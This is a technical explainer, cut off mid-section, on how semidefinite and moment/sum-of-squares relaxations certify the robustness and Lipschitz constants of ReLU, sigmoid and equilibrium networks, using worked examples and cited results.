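# Moment and sum-of-squares hierarchies for verifying neural networks

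## Network verification as an optimisation problem

The moment and sum-of-squares hierarchy is a method for bounding the largest or smallest value of a polynomial whose variables must satisfy polynomial equations and inequalities. It is a sequence of convex optimisation problems, each larger than the one before, whose optimal values approach the true answer. One of its newer applications is verifying neural networks, which means proving that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some set. For example, one might prove that no slight change to a picture of a handwritten 3 makes the network classify it as an 8. Testing cannot prove this, because the set contains infinitely many inputs and failing to find a bad one does not show that none exists.

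### Networks, input sets and margins

A feed-forward network passes an input vector x through a series of layers. With h₀ = x, the k-th hidden layer computes hₖ = ReLU(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where the weight matrix Wₖ and the vector bₖ are fixed by training. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), sets every negative entry to zero. A classifier then computes one score per class as a linear function of the last hidden layer and predicts the class with the highest score. The input set is usually a box around a given input x̄, in which each coordinate may change by at most ε. For an image, each pixel may become slightly lighter or darker.

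For the true class and one wrong class, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) defines the margin as the wrong class's score minus the true class's score, and maximises it over the box. If the maximum is negative, the true class scores higher than that wrong class for every input in the box. The network is robust at x̄ if this holds for every wrong class. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) states the problem more generally, as maximising any linear function of the outputs over a box, which also covers limits on a single output.

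Finding the exact maximum is NP-hard, so many methods compute a certified upper bound, a number that is provably at least as large as the true maximum. A bound below zero proves the network safe, but a bound above zero is inconclusive, because either the network is unsafe or the bound is too loose. *(DNN)²* (2026), a paper on tighter relaxations, still lists such inconclusive results on safe networks as a weakness of the standard semidefinite method. Any single input gives a lower bound on the maximum, so an attack that finds an input with a positive margin proves the network unsafe, but a failed attack does not prove it safe.

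When the problem is a minimisation, a lower bound gives the guarantee instead of an upper bound. For example, Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, looks for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification.

### Undecided neurons and interval bounds

Without the ReLUs a network would be a linear function, and maximising it over a box would be trivial. The difficulty added by the ReLUs depends on how many of them can switch between their two branches within the input set. Interval arithmetic gives a quick first estimate of this number by bounding the input v = w·x + b to each ReLU. In the first layer, over the box of half-width ε around x̄, v ranges exactly from w·x̄ + b − ε‖w‖₁ to w·x̄ + b + ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. In deeper layers, the upper bound on v combines each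 positive weight with the upper bound of the neuron feeding it and each negative weight with the lower bound. These intervals remain valid but widen from layer to layer, because the calculation allows for all neurons in a layer reaching their extremes at once, even when no single input could cause that.

If the upper bound on v is at most zero, the neuron outputs 0 on the whole input set. If the lower bound is at least zero, it outputs v itself. In both cases the neuron is determined, and a linear expression can replace it. A neuron whose interval contains both negative and positive values is undecided (much of the literature calls it unstable). With k undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of branches, and Zhang notes that most exact methods take time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case.

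### A running example

Raghunathan and colleagues compare relaxations on a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with −1 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1.

The two ReLU outputs are z₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂). Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range from −2 to 2, so both neurons are undecided. The true maximum of f is 2. Where both ReLU inputs are positive, f equals their sum, 2x₁, which is at most 2. Where only one is positive, f equals that input, which is also at most 2, and where neither is positive, f is 0. The input (1, 0) attains the maximum. Interval arithmetic alone gives an upper bound of 2 + 2 = 4, which f cannot reach because z₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and z₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

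A relaxation enlarges the set of permitted points until the optimisation becomes easy. All the true points stay in the set, so the maximum can rise but never fall, and the relaxed maximum is a valid upper bound. The usual linear relaxation replaces the bent graph of a ReLU by a triangle. If v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the triangle consists of the pairs (v, z) with z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), the last condition being the straight line that joins the two ends of the graph. Here l = −2 and u = 2, so the line is z ≤ v/2 + 1. Adding the two inequalities gives

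z₁ + z₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The linear program attains 3 at the input (1, 0) with z₁ = z₂ = 3/2, whereas both neurons output 1 at that input in the actual network. The triangle is the smallest convex set containing the graph of one ReLU over its input interval, so no convex relaxation of a single neuron can be tighter. The excess comes from bounding the two neurons separately, and a tighter relaxation has to link them.

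### Semidefinite programs

Semidefinite programming provides such a link. A symmetric matrix M is positive semidefinite if yᵀMy ≥ 0 for every vector y or, equivalently, if it has no negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, m) and (m, s) is positive semidefinite exactly when s ≥ m². The same inequality holds whenever m is the average of a quantity and s is the average of its square, with equality only if the quantity never varies. Geometrically, a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when there are vectors p₁, …, pₙ such that the entry in row i and column j is the inner product pᵢ·pⱼ.

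A semidefinite program optimises a linear function of the entries of a symmetric matrix M, subject to linear constraints on those entries and the condition that M is positive semidefinite. *Semidefinite Programming* (Vandenberghe and Boyd, 1996) presents it as an extension of linear programming. For each fixed vector y, the condition yᵀMy ≥ 0 is one linear inequality in the entries of M, so a semidefinite program amounts to a linear program with infinitely many constraints, and its feasible region can have a curved boundary. The region is still convex, because any weighted average of two positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite, so every local optimum is global. Interior-point methods reach a given accuracy in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Vandenberghe and Boyd's rough rule is 5 to 50 iterations, each requiring about as much computation as a least-squares problem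 of the same size.

### The first-order relaxation

To bring a network into this form, we first rewrite each ReLU with polynomials, using the fact that z = ReLU(v) holds exactly when z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0. The box in the running example becomes x₁² ≤ 1 and x₂² ≤ 1. We then collect the number 1 and all the variables in a vector q = (1, x₁, x₂, z₁, z₂) and form the 5 × 5 matrix P = qqᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of q. We write P[z₁x₂] for the entry that stands for z₁x₂, and similarly for the others. Every constraint is then linear in P. For instance, z₁² = z₁(x₁ + x₂) becomes P[z₁²] = P[z₁x₁] + P[z₁x₂]. The remaining difficulty is that P must have the form qqᵀ, which means that it is positive semidefinite and has rank one. The first-order relaxation keeps positive semidefiniteness and drops the rank condition, so P[x₂²] only has to be at least the square of P[x₂],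 not equal to it. The gap arises because the solver may return a matrix that no input to the network could produce, with a value above the true maximum. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, recall the standard criterion that the relaxation is exact if and only if it has an optimal solution of rank one.

The geometric description gives the value for the running example by hand. Let the entries of P be inner products of five vectors: e for the constant 1, p₁ and p₂ for the inputs, r₁ and r₂ for the ReLU outputs. Then e has length 1, the box constraints limit p₁ and p₂ to length at most 1, and the quantity to maximise is e·r₁ + e·r₂. The ReLU equation becomes r₁·r₁ = r₁·(p₁ + p₂), which places r₁ on a sphere that has the segment from the origin to p₁ + p₂ as a diameter. On that sphere e·r₁ is at most half of e·(p₁ +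 p₂) plus half the length of p₁ + p₂. The same holds for r₂ with p₁ − p₂. Adding the two gives

e·r₁ + e·r₂ ≤ e·p₁ + ½(|p₁ + p₂| + |p₁ − p₂|).

The first term is at most 1. The parallelogram law gives |p₁ + p₂|² + |p₁ − p₂|² = 2|p₁|² + 2|p₂|² ≤ 4, so the two lengths add up to at most 2√2. The bound is therefore 1 + √2, about 2.414. Taking p₁ = e and p₂ as a unit vector perpendicular to e attains this bound and satisfies the remaining inequalities.

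The optimal matrix has rank two and equals the average of two tables of products, one for the input (1, 1) with outputs z ≈ (1.707, 0.707) and one for the input (1, −1) with outputs z ≈ (0.707, 1.707). The real network outputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) at these inputs. The expression z₁(z₁ − x₁ − x₂) equals −½ in the first table and +½ in the second, so the ReLU equation fails at both points but holds on average, which is all the relaxation requires. Higher orders of the hierarchy add products of more variables to the matrix, which restricts which averages are feasible.

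The difference between the linear bound of 3 and the semidefinite bound of 2.414 matters only for some properties. If safety means f(x) < 2.5, only the semidefinite bound proves it. If safety means f(x) < 2.2, neither bound proves it, even though the property is true.

On larger networks the difference can be much greater. Raghunathan and colleagues took one hidden layer of m neurons with d inputs, random weights of +1 or −1 and the box [−1, 1]ᵈ, and bounded the sum of the neurons' outputs. The linear relaxation's bound is at least md/2. With high probability the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times m√d + d√m, so for m = d the ratio between the two bounds grows at least like the square root of the width. For a single neuron, however, the triangle relaxation is at least as tight as the semidefinite one, which can be tighter only when several neurons share inputs.

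### From Shor's relaxation to neural networks

The first-order relaxation is about thirty years older than its use on networks. It is named after Naum Shor. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2020), in *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks*, credit him with the first attempt to bound a quadratic problem by solving a semidefinite program. Shor (1990), in *Dual quadratic estimates in polynomial and Boolean programming*, cites three papers from 1987, one on quadratic problems and two on global minima of polynomials. Efficient algorithms came slightly later. Vandenberghe and Boyd date the breakthrough to 1988, when Yurii Nesterov and Arkadi Nemirovsky showed that interior-point methods extend in principle to all convex problems.

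Two works around 2000 extended the single relaxation to a hierarchy. Parrilo's doctoral thesis in control theory, *Structured semidefinite programs and semialgebraic geometry methods in robustness and optimization* (2000), showed how semidefinite programming can search for sum-of-squares decompositions of polynomials, and used them to prove that systems of polynomial equations and inequalities have no solution. In verification, this method proves f ≤ γ by writing γ − f as an expression in squares and constraints that cannot be negative on the input set. In 2001, Jean Bernard Lasserre derived closely related programs from the dual side, using matrices of averages like P but with products of higher degree. The values of these programs converge to the true optimum as the degree increases, provided the feasible set is bounded and an easily met technical condition holds.

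In 2018, Raghunathan and colleagues extended the first-order relaxation to ReLU networks with any number of layers. One of their test networks had three hidden layers and classified images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They had trained it to resist attacks but not to suit any particular certificate. At ε = 0.1 on pixel values, the semidefinite bound failed to certify 18% of 1,000 test images, while the linear relaxation certified none. An attack succeeded on 9%, which left about 9% neither certified nor successfully attacked. Without interval bounds on the intermediate layers, the semidefinite program left more than 90% of the images uncertified. The semidefinite program took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 for the linear program.

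Researchers first applied hierarchies proper to neural networks in 2020, to estimate the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change. If L bounds this ratio for the margin, a perturbation of size ε can raise the margin by at most Lε. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, used a hierarchy of linear programs, but their formulation required differentiable activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Chen and colleagues then applied Lasserre's semidefinite hierarchy to ReLU networks by describing both the ReLU and its derivative with polynomial constraints. Their solvers could not handle the complete second-order relaxation even at modest numbers of variables, so they imposed the second-order conditions only on selected groups of variables.

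## Writing a network as polynomial constraints

The hierarchy works only with polynomials, so the first step is to describe the network and the input set by polynomial equations and inequalities. This encoding is exact if the points that satisfy it are precisely the values the network can take on the input set. Some encodings, called enclosures, contain all of these points and some others. An enclosure still gives valid bounds, but its optimum may lie above the network's true maximum, and further computation cannot remove the excess. As before, v is the input to an activation function and z is its output.

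### ReLU, its derivative and the sign function

The ReLU constraints z ≥ 0, z ≥ v and z(z − v) = 0 are exact and have degree at most two. If every hidden neuron has its own variable, verifying a ReLU network of any depth is therefore a quadratic problem.

Bounding a Lipschitz constant also requires the derivative u of the ReLU, which is 1 for v > 0 and 0 for v < 0. Chen and colleagues (2020) encode it as u(u − 1) = 0 and (u − ½)v ≥ 0. The equation restricts u to 0 or 1, and the inequality forces u = 1 when v is positive and u = 0 when v is negative. At v = 0, both values satisfy the constraints. No polynomial encoding can avoid this, because equations and non-strict inequalities describe closed sets, and a closed set that contains the graph on both sides of the jump also contains the limit points at v = 0. The encoding is therefore exact if we define the derivative at zero as the set {0,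 1}.

Binary neural networks save memory and computation by restricting weights to −1, 0 and 1, and use the sign function as their activation. Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, encode a = sign(b) as a² = 1 and ab ≥ 0. Substituting a = 2u − 1 turns this into the previous encoding. It is exact except at b = 0, where a real network follows a fixed convention, such as sign(0) = 1, but the constraints also allow −1. Yang and colleagues therefore state only that every true computation satisfies the constraints.

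The exception can matter in deeper layers. Suppose a neuron receives b = a₁ + a₂ from two earlier neurons and has no bias. Whenever a₁ and a₂ differ, b is zero and the constraints allow either output, so the optimization can use whichever one raises the objective. A non-integer bias rules this out, because the rest of the sum is always an integer. Values very close to zero cause a separate problem because, as Yang and colleagues point out, rounding errors can easily flip the sign of a computed value such as −1.95 × 10⁻¹⁴.

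### Input sets

A box can be written as polynomial constraints in two ways. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) uses two linear inequalities per coordinate, one for the lower limit and one for the upper. Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues use one quadratic inequality, (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ + ε)(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − ε) ≤ 0. Both versions are exact, but their first-order relaxations differ. The linear version limits only the matrix entry P[xᵢ] and leaves P[xᵢ²] without an upper bound. In the running example, this would allow the vector p₂ to be arbitrarily long, so the first-order bound would be infinite. The quadratic version becomes P[xᵢ²] ≤ 1 in that example and gives the bound of 2.414. Newton and Papachristodoulou can recover the quadratic version because their certificates may multiply constraints.

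A Euclidean ball of radius ε needs a single quadratic inequality, Σ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)² ≤ ε², and this encoding is exact too. The shape of the input set can change the quality of the relaxation. If we replace the box in the running example by the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the true maximum is still 2, because the disc contains the point (1, 0). The first-order bound is again the largest value of

e·p₁ + ½(|p₁ + p₂| + |p₁ − p₂|),

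but now |p₁|² + |p₂|² ≤ 1. By the parallelogram law, the squares of the two lengths add up to at most 2, so the lengths themselves add up to at most 2. The bound is therefore 1 + 1 = 2, which is exact. On the box, both inputs could have length 1 at once, and the excess of 0.414 came from that freedom.

### Sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, are built from exponentials, and no finite set of polynomial constraints describes their graphs exactly. The usual substitute is a sector inequality, which keeps z between two straight lines. For the sigmoid, Newton and Papachristodoulou give

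(z − 0.5)(0.25v + 0.5 − z) ≥ 0.

The product is non-negative exactly when z lies between the horizontal line at 0.5 and the sigmoid's tangent at v = 0, where the curve is steepest. They call this bound very conservative. At v = 4, for example, the sigmoid is about 0.98, but the sector allows any z from 0.5 to 1.5. Interval bounds on z remove the values above the largest possible output. The corresponding sector for tanh is z(v − z) ≥ 0, which places z between 0 and v.

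The hierarchy converges to the optimum of the encoding, which can be far from the network's true optimum when the encoding uses sectors. For example, f(x) = tanh(x) + tanh(−x) is zero for all −2 ≤ x ≤ 2 because the two terms cancel. But if z₁ and z₂ stand for the two terms, the sectors and the interval bound z ≤ tanh(2) ≈ 0.964 allow z₁ = 0.964 and z₂ = 0 at x = 2. The encoded maximum is 0.964, and no relaxation order can give a smaller bound.

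A tighter enclosure reduces the excess. *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022) uses interval bounds to narrow the single sector. When |v| ≤ 2, tanh(v) lies between 0.482v and v, because the line through the origin with slope tanh(2)/2 meets the curve at v = ±2. In the example, this lowers the encoded maximum from 0.964 to about 0.50. The same paper recommends two overlapping sectors when the interval bounds are wide. Newton and Papachristodoulou place one sector on each side of the origin so that the enclosure follows the curve as it changes from bending upwards to bending downwards, which doubles the number of inequalities. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (2019) encloses tanh in the intersection of three sectors. Each of these regions still has positive area, so some excess can remain at every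 order.

Slope constraints relate pairs of neurons. For tanh, the difference between two neurons' outputs divided by the difference between their inputs lies between 0 and 1, and for the sigmoid it lies between 0 and 0.25. A network with n neurons has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, many of them in non-adjacent layers. Newton and Papachristodoulou leave these constraints out because they would destroy the sparsity that keeps the computation manageable.

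Another option is to change the activation function. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) proposes replacing tanh with z = cv/√(1 + c²v²), where c > 0. This function has a similar S shape and can be encoded exactly, for instance as z²(1 + c²v²) = c²v² with vz ≥ 0. The encoding needs no interval bounds from earlier layers, and it introduces no error when the controller is designed with this function. If it is used to approximate an existing tanh network, the constraints may exclude the network's true values, so a bound computed from them is guaranteed only after allowing for the difference between the two functions.

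Networks whose activations are polynomials need no enclosure, because an equation such as z = v² describes the neuron exactly. Their class scores are then polynomials in the input. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) uses this to compute the Euclidean distance from an input to the nearest point where the top score ties with another. It uses homotopy continuation instead of the moment and sum-of-squares hierarchy. Homotopy continuation starts from a polynomial system with known solutions and follows every solution as the system is gradually deformed into the one to be solved. The result is exact whenever the computation finishes, but a standard upper bound on the number of solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Learning Polynomial Activation Functions for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Nie and Tang, 2025) applies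 the hierarchy to such networks, but to learn the coefficients of the activations rather than to verify a trained network.

### The Lipschitz constant as a polynomial problem

Consider one class score F(x) = cᵀhₘ of a ReLU network with m hidden layers. The chain rule gives its gradient as

g = W₁ᵀ diag(u₁) W₂ᵀ diag(u₂) … Wₘᵀ diag(uₘ) c,

where uₖ collects the ReLU derivatives in layer k and diag(uₖ) is the diagonal matrix with these entries. If every input coordinate may move by at most a small ε, the score changes by at most about ε Σ|gᵢ|. The Lipschitz constant for such perturbations is therefore the largest value of Σ|gᵢ| over the input set. Absolute values are not polynomials, but Σ|gᵢ| equals the maximum of t·g over all vectors t with entries between −1 and 1. The problem becomes

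maximise tᵀ W₁ᵀ diag(u₁) W₂ᵀ diag(u₂) … Wₘᵀ diag(uₘ) c

subject to tᵢ² ≤ 1, the derivative constraints in every layer, the ReLU constraints in the first m − 1 layers and the constraints of the input set. The ReLU constraints are there because the derivatives in later layers depend on the outputs of earlier ones. When we multiply out the objective, every term contains one entry of t and one entry of each of u₁, …, uₘ, multiplied by fixed weights. The objective therefore has degree m + 1.

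The chain rule can fail where a function has a kink. Chen and colleagues give the example of a map that sends x to the pair (x, x) and then takes the larger entry, which returns x. If the derivative of the maximum is set to zero at ties, the chain rule gives a derivative of zero everywhere, as if the function were constant. They prove that if the input set is convex, the optimum of their ReLU encoding is a valid Lipschitz constant, so the encoding cannot underestimate in this way.

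It is not always the smallest one, though. Take f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), which is flat between −1 and 1 and has slope 1 outside. The objective is t(u₁ + u₂). The first neuron can have derivative 1 only if x ≥ 1 and the second only if x ≤ −1, so the optimum is 1, the correct Lipschitz constant. Latorre and colleagues used only 0 ≤ u ≤ 1, which holds for any activation with slopes in that range but does not link u to x. Their constraints would give 2 here. Without the two biases, f(x) = x, and the Lipschitz constant is still 1. Both kinks then lie at x = 0, where both derivatives may equal 1, so the optimum of Chen and colleagues' encoding also rises to 2.

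In the running example, the gradient is (u₁ + u₂, u₁ − u₂), and the objective is

t₁(u₁ + u₂) + t₂(u₁ − u₂),

which has degree 2 because there is one hidden layer. Its maximum is 2, for example with u₁ = t₁ = t₂ = 1 and u₂ = 0. This is the true Lipschitz constant, since f rises from 0 to 2 between (0, 0) and (1, 0). No point of the box is more than 1 away from the origin in any coordinate, so it follows that f ≤ 2 on the whole box, which is the exact maximum.

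The first-order relaxation does not give this value. The constraint u² = u requires the vectors representing the derivatives to have the form qᵢ = ½(e + wᵢ), where e, w₁ and w₂ are unit vectors. The best choice of t₁ and t₂ gives |q₁ + q₂| + |q₁ − q₂|, which is at most 1 + ½|w₁ + w₂| + ½|w₁ − w₂|. The squares of the last two terms add up to 1, so their sum is at most √2. The relaxation attains 1 + √2 when w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and their sum points along e. On this example, using the Lipschitz constant gives the same bound of 2.414 as relaxing the verification problem directly.

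### Lowering the degree with extra variables

A first-order relaxation can represent products of two variables but not of three. The Lipschitz problem for two hidden layers has a cubic objective, so it needs either a higher-order relaxation or a reformulation. The reformulation replaces each term t·u₁·u₂ with t·s and adds the constraint s = u₁u₂, which makes both the objective and the new constraint quadratic. The problem's optimum does not change, because the old variables determine the new one.

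Introducing a variable for each product of two neurons, one from each layer, adds p₁p₂ variables and as many equations, where p₁ and p₂ are the layer widths. For two layers of 100 neurons, this adds 10,000 of each, so the first-order matrix has more than 10,000 rows. In 2020, Chen and colleagues reported that no semidefinite solver could handle matrices of this size. They kept the cubic objective and added small matrices that covered only the cubic terms.

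Grouping the products is much cheaper. If we compute the gradient from the output backwards, as in training, we can define

y = diag(u₁) W₂ᵀ diag(u₂) c.

Each entry of y is one derivative from the first layer times a linear combination of derivatives from the second, so the definition is quadratic. The objective becomes tᵀW₁ᵀy, which is also quadratic. This version needs only p₁ new variables, which is 100 instead of 10,000. In both versions, however, the first-order relaxation enforces the defining equations only on average, so its bound is never tighter than the bound from the complete second-order relaxation of the original problem.

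Polynomial activations involve the same choice between degree and size. If each of m hidden layers uses the activation z = v², a class score is a polynomial of degree 2ᵐ in the input alone. Keeping a variable for every hidden neuron makes all constraints quadratic, but the number of variables grows with the number of neurons.

### Monotone equilibrium networks

An equilibrium network replaces the stack of hidden layers by one layer whose output feeds back into itself. Its hidden vector solves the fixed-point equation

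z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b),

and the class scores are linear in z. In the monotone version, the training method restricts W so that yᵀ(I − W)y ≥ m|y|² for every vector y and some fixed m > 0. This guarantees exactly one solution z for each input and algorithms that converge to it.

Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, encode the equilibrium equation z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b) with the ordinary ReLU constraints: z ≥ 0, z ≥ Wz + Ux + b and, for each neuron, the product of z and z − Wz − Ux − b equal to zero. Polynomial constraints can include z on both sides, so the encoding is exact and does not need to represent the iterations that compute z. The number of variables is the input dimension plus the number of hidden neurons. Monotone deep equilibrium models reach competitive accuracy with a single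 small layer, which makes them well suited to semidefinite methods.

The paper builds three certification models on this encoding, all at first order:

- The Robustness Model maximises the margin for each wrong class over the input set, as in the verification problem for ordinary networks. Ten classes require up to nine semidefinite programs per image.
- The Lipschitz Model bounds the Lipschitz constant L once, over a ball large enough to contain all the test images. An image is then robust if 2εL is smaller than the gap between its two highest scores, because the top score can fall by εL while the other rises by εL.
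- The Ellipsoid Model searches for the smallest ellipsoid that provably contains all outputs for the given input set. The image is robust if the true class has the highest score everywhere in the ellipsoid. This takes one program per image and also describes the range of possible outputs.

The Lipschitz Model depends on the grouped variables described above. Differentiating the fixed-point equation gives J = diag(u)(WJ + U), where J has one row per hidden neuron and one column per input. For the network in the experiments, J would add 87 × 784 = 68,208 variables. Chen and colleagues instead use two vectors, r and y, where y = diag(u)r and the weights on the class scores determine r − Wᵀy. These vectors add only 174 variables and keep the problem quadratic.

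In 2021 they tested the models on a laptop, using a network with 87 hidden neurons and the first 100 MNIST test images. The table gives the number of images certified. The last column counts the images on which a standard gradient-based attack failed, which is an upper limit on the number any sound method could certify.

| Perturbation | Robustness Model | Lipschitz Model | Ellipsoid Model | Attack failed |
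|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball, ε = 0.1 | 99 | 91 | 99 | 99 |
| Box, ε = 0.01 | 99 | 24 | 92 | 99 |
| Box, ε = 0.05 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| Box, ε = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Solution time | 1,350 s per image | 1,500 s in total | 500 s per image | – |

For the Euclidean ball and the smallest box, the Robustness Model certifies every image except one, which the network misclassifies. For the box with ε = 0.05, 58 images are neither certified nor successfully attacked, so the first-order bound, the attack or both are too weak for those images. The only earlier certification method for these networks, a closed formula for the Lipschitz constant, certified 91 images on the Euclidean ball, as many as the Lipschitz Model, but none on any of the boxes.

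Chen and colleagues conclude that these networks are much less robust to box perturbations than to Euclidean ones. However, part of the difference in the table arises because they use the same ε for both, which makes the box much larger than the ball. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, the corners of the box are at Euclidean distance 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the centre, 28 times the radius of the ball.

Matrix size limits all three models, because the solver that Chen and colleagues used could only handle matrices with fewer than 5,000 rows. For this network, the Robustness and Ellipsoid Models each need a matrix with 872 rows, and the Lipschitz Model needs one with 1,937. Most of these rows come from the 784 pixels rather than the hidden layer, so a small equilibrium layer does not help with larger images.

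## How the hierarchy works, with a worked example

Once encoded, a verification problem amounts to finding the largest value f* of a polynomial f(x) over a set K, where x collects every variable of the encoding, including those for hidden neurons. K is the set of points that satisfy polynomial inequalities g₁(x) ≥ 0, …, gₘ(x) ≥ 0 and equations h₁(x) = 0, …, hₗ(x) = 0. The hierarchy approximates f* in two ways. The moment side is an optimisation over averages of monomials, and the sum-of-squares side is a search for a proof that f cannot exceed some number γ on K. At each relaxation order d, both sides are semidefinite programs, and each is the dual of the other.

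### Moments and pseudo-averages

The maximum f* is also the largest average that f can have under a probability distribution on K. No average exceeds the maximum, and a distribution concentrated at a maximiser attains it. Lasserre (2018), in *The Moment-SOS hierarchy*, derives the moment side from this restatement. The restatement helps because the average of a polynomial is linear in the averages of its monomials. For example, the average of 3x₁x₂ − x₁² is three times the average of x₁x₂ minus the average of x₁². The averages of the monomials are called moments, and taking them as the unknowns makes the objective linear, whatever the degree of f.

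The difficulty is now in the constraints, because most lists of numbers are not the moments of any distribution. *Moments for polynomial optimization* (Henrion, 2023) gives a one-variable example where x has average 1 and x² has average 0. The polynomial (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x² would then have average −1, which is impossible because a square is never negative. Characterising all valid lists exactly is as hard as the original problem, so the hierarchy imposes only conditions of this kind, using squares of limited degree.

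At order d, we look for a pseudo-average L, a rule that assigns a number L(p) to every polynomial p of degree at most 2d. L must be linear and satisfy L(1) = 1, but it need not come from a distribution. The entries P[z₁x₂] and P[x₂²] of the first-order matrix were values of such a pseudo-average. A true average of a square is never negative, so we also require L(q²) ≥ 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most d.

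This requirement covers infinitely many polynomials q, but a single matrix expresses all of it. The moment matrix of order d has one row and one column for each monomial of degree at most d, and the entry in row a and column b is L(ab). If c is the vector of coefficients of q, then L(q²) = cᵀMc, where M is the moment matrix. The requirement therefore holds for every q exactly when M is positive semidefinite. For two variables at order one, the matrix has the rows

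- (1, L(x₁), L(x₂))
- (L(x₁), L(x₁²), L(x₁x₂))
- (L(x₂), L(x₁x₂), L(x₂²)).

Order two adds rows for x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The resulting 6 × 6 matrix has 21 entries on or above the diagonal but only 15 different moments, because some products are the same. For instance, x₁² times x₂² equals x₁x₂ times x₁x₂, so these two entries must be equal. At order one all the products are different, so the matrix has no such forced equalities.

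### Localizing matrices and the order-d program

So far, nothing links L to the set K. If a distribution is supported on points where g(x) ≥ 0, then g·q² also has a non-negative average for every q. The hierarchy imposes this condition on L by requiring the localizing matrix of g to be positive semidefinite. The entry of this matrix in row a and column b is L(g·a·b). *Finite convergence of the Moment-SOS hierarchy under hidden convexity* (2026) equivalently describes the localizing matrix as the moment matrix of a new sequence, in which g weights every moment.

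For example, take g = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is nonnegative exactly on the unit disc. The entry of its localizing matrix in row x₁ and column x₂ is L(x₁x₂) − L(x₁³x₂) − L(x₁x₂³). This entry contains moments of degree four, so it can appear only at order two or higher. At order one, the localizing matrix has the single entry L(g), and the condition is L(x₁²) + L(x₂²) ≤ 1. In general, the rows at order d are the monomials of degree at most d − ⌈deg(g)/2⌉.

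An equation h(x) = 0 gives a stronger condition, because the product of h with any polynomial is zero on K. We require L(h·p) = 0 for every monomial p of degree at most 2d − deg h. These are linear equations in the moments. For instance, the equation x₁² = 1 gives L(x₁²p) = L(p), so we can replace x₁² with 1 wherever it occurs.

The order-d moment program maximises L(f) over all pseudo-averages that satisfy these conditions. Every true distribution on K remains feasible, so the optimal value is at least f*. Raising d only adds conditions, so the bound never gets worse. The lowest possible order is half the largest degree in the problem, rounded up. For quadratic problems this is order one, which gives Shor's relaxation.

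Maximising x₁x₂ over the unit disc is a small example of the whole procedure. The square (x₁ − x₂)² must have a non-negative pseudo-average, so 2L(x₁x₂) ≤ L(x₁²) + L(x₂²). The localizing condition limits the right-hand side to at most 1, so L(x₁x₂) ≤ ½. The point (1/√2, 1/√2) attains this bound, so the order-one relaxation is exact.

### Sums of squares and Gram matrices

On the other side of the hierarchy, f* is the smallest γ for which γ − f is non-negative on all of K. Checking non-negativity directly is hard, so we look for an algebraic identity that makes it obvious. In the simplest case, with no constraints, the identity expresses γ − f as a sum of squares. *Global optimization of low-rank polynomials* (2025) notes that any such expression certifies non-negativity.

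Semidefinite programming can search for these expressions. Let v be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d. A polynomial p of degree at most 2d is a sum of squares exactly when p = vᵀQv for some positive semidefinite matrix Q, called a Gram matrix of p. To get from Q to the squares, we write Q as a sum of products qqᵀ of vectors, and each vector holds the coefficients of one squared polynomial. For 1 + x + x² and v = (1, x), the only Gram matrix has rows (1, ½) and (½, 1). Its eigenvectors give

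1 + x + x² = ¾(1 + x)² + ¼(1 − x)².

At higher degrees a polynomial usually has many Gram matrices, and only some of them are positive semidefinite. Henrion's example is 1 + x + x² + x³ + x⁴ with v = (1, x, x²). Its Gram matrices have the rows (1, ½, −u), (½, 1 + 2u, ½) and (−u, ½, 1), where u can be any number. Changing u doesn't change the polynomial, because the 2ux² from the middle entry cancels the −2ux² from the two −u entries. With u = 0 the matrix is positive semidefinite. With u = −½ it has a negative eigenvalue, because its middle diagonal entry is zero while other entries in that row are not. A semidefinite solver searches for values of free numbers like u that make the matrix positive semidefinite.

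Some polynomials are non-negative everywhere but are not sums of squares. The best-known example is the Motzkin polynomial, 1 + x₁²x₂²(x₁² + x₂² − 3). Non-negativity on the whole space guarantees a sum of squares only for polynomials in one variable, polynomials of degree two, and polynomials of degree four in two variables.

### The order-d certificate

On a constrained set, the identity can also use the constraints. A certificate of order d has the form

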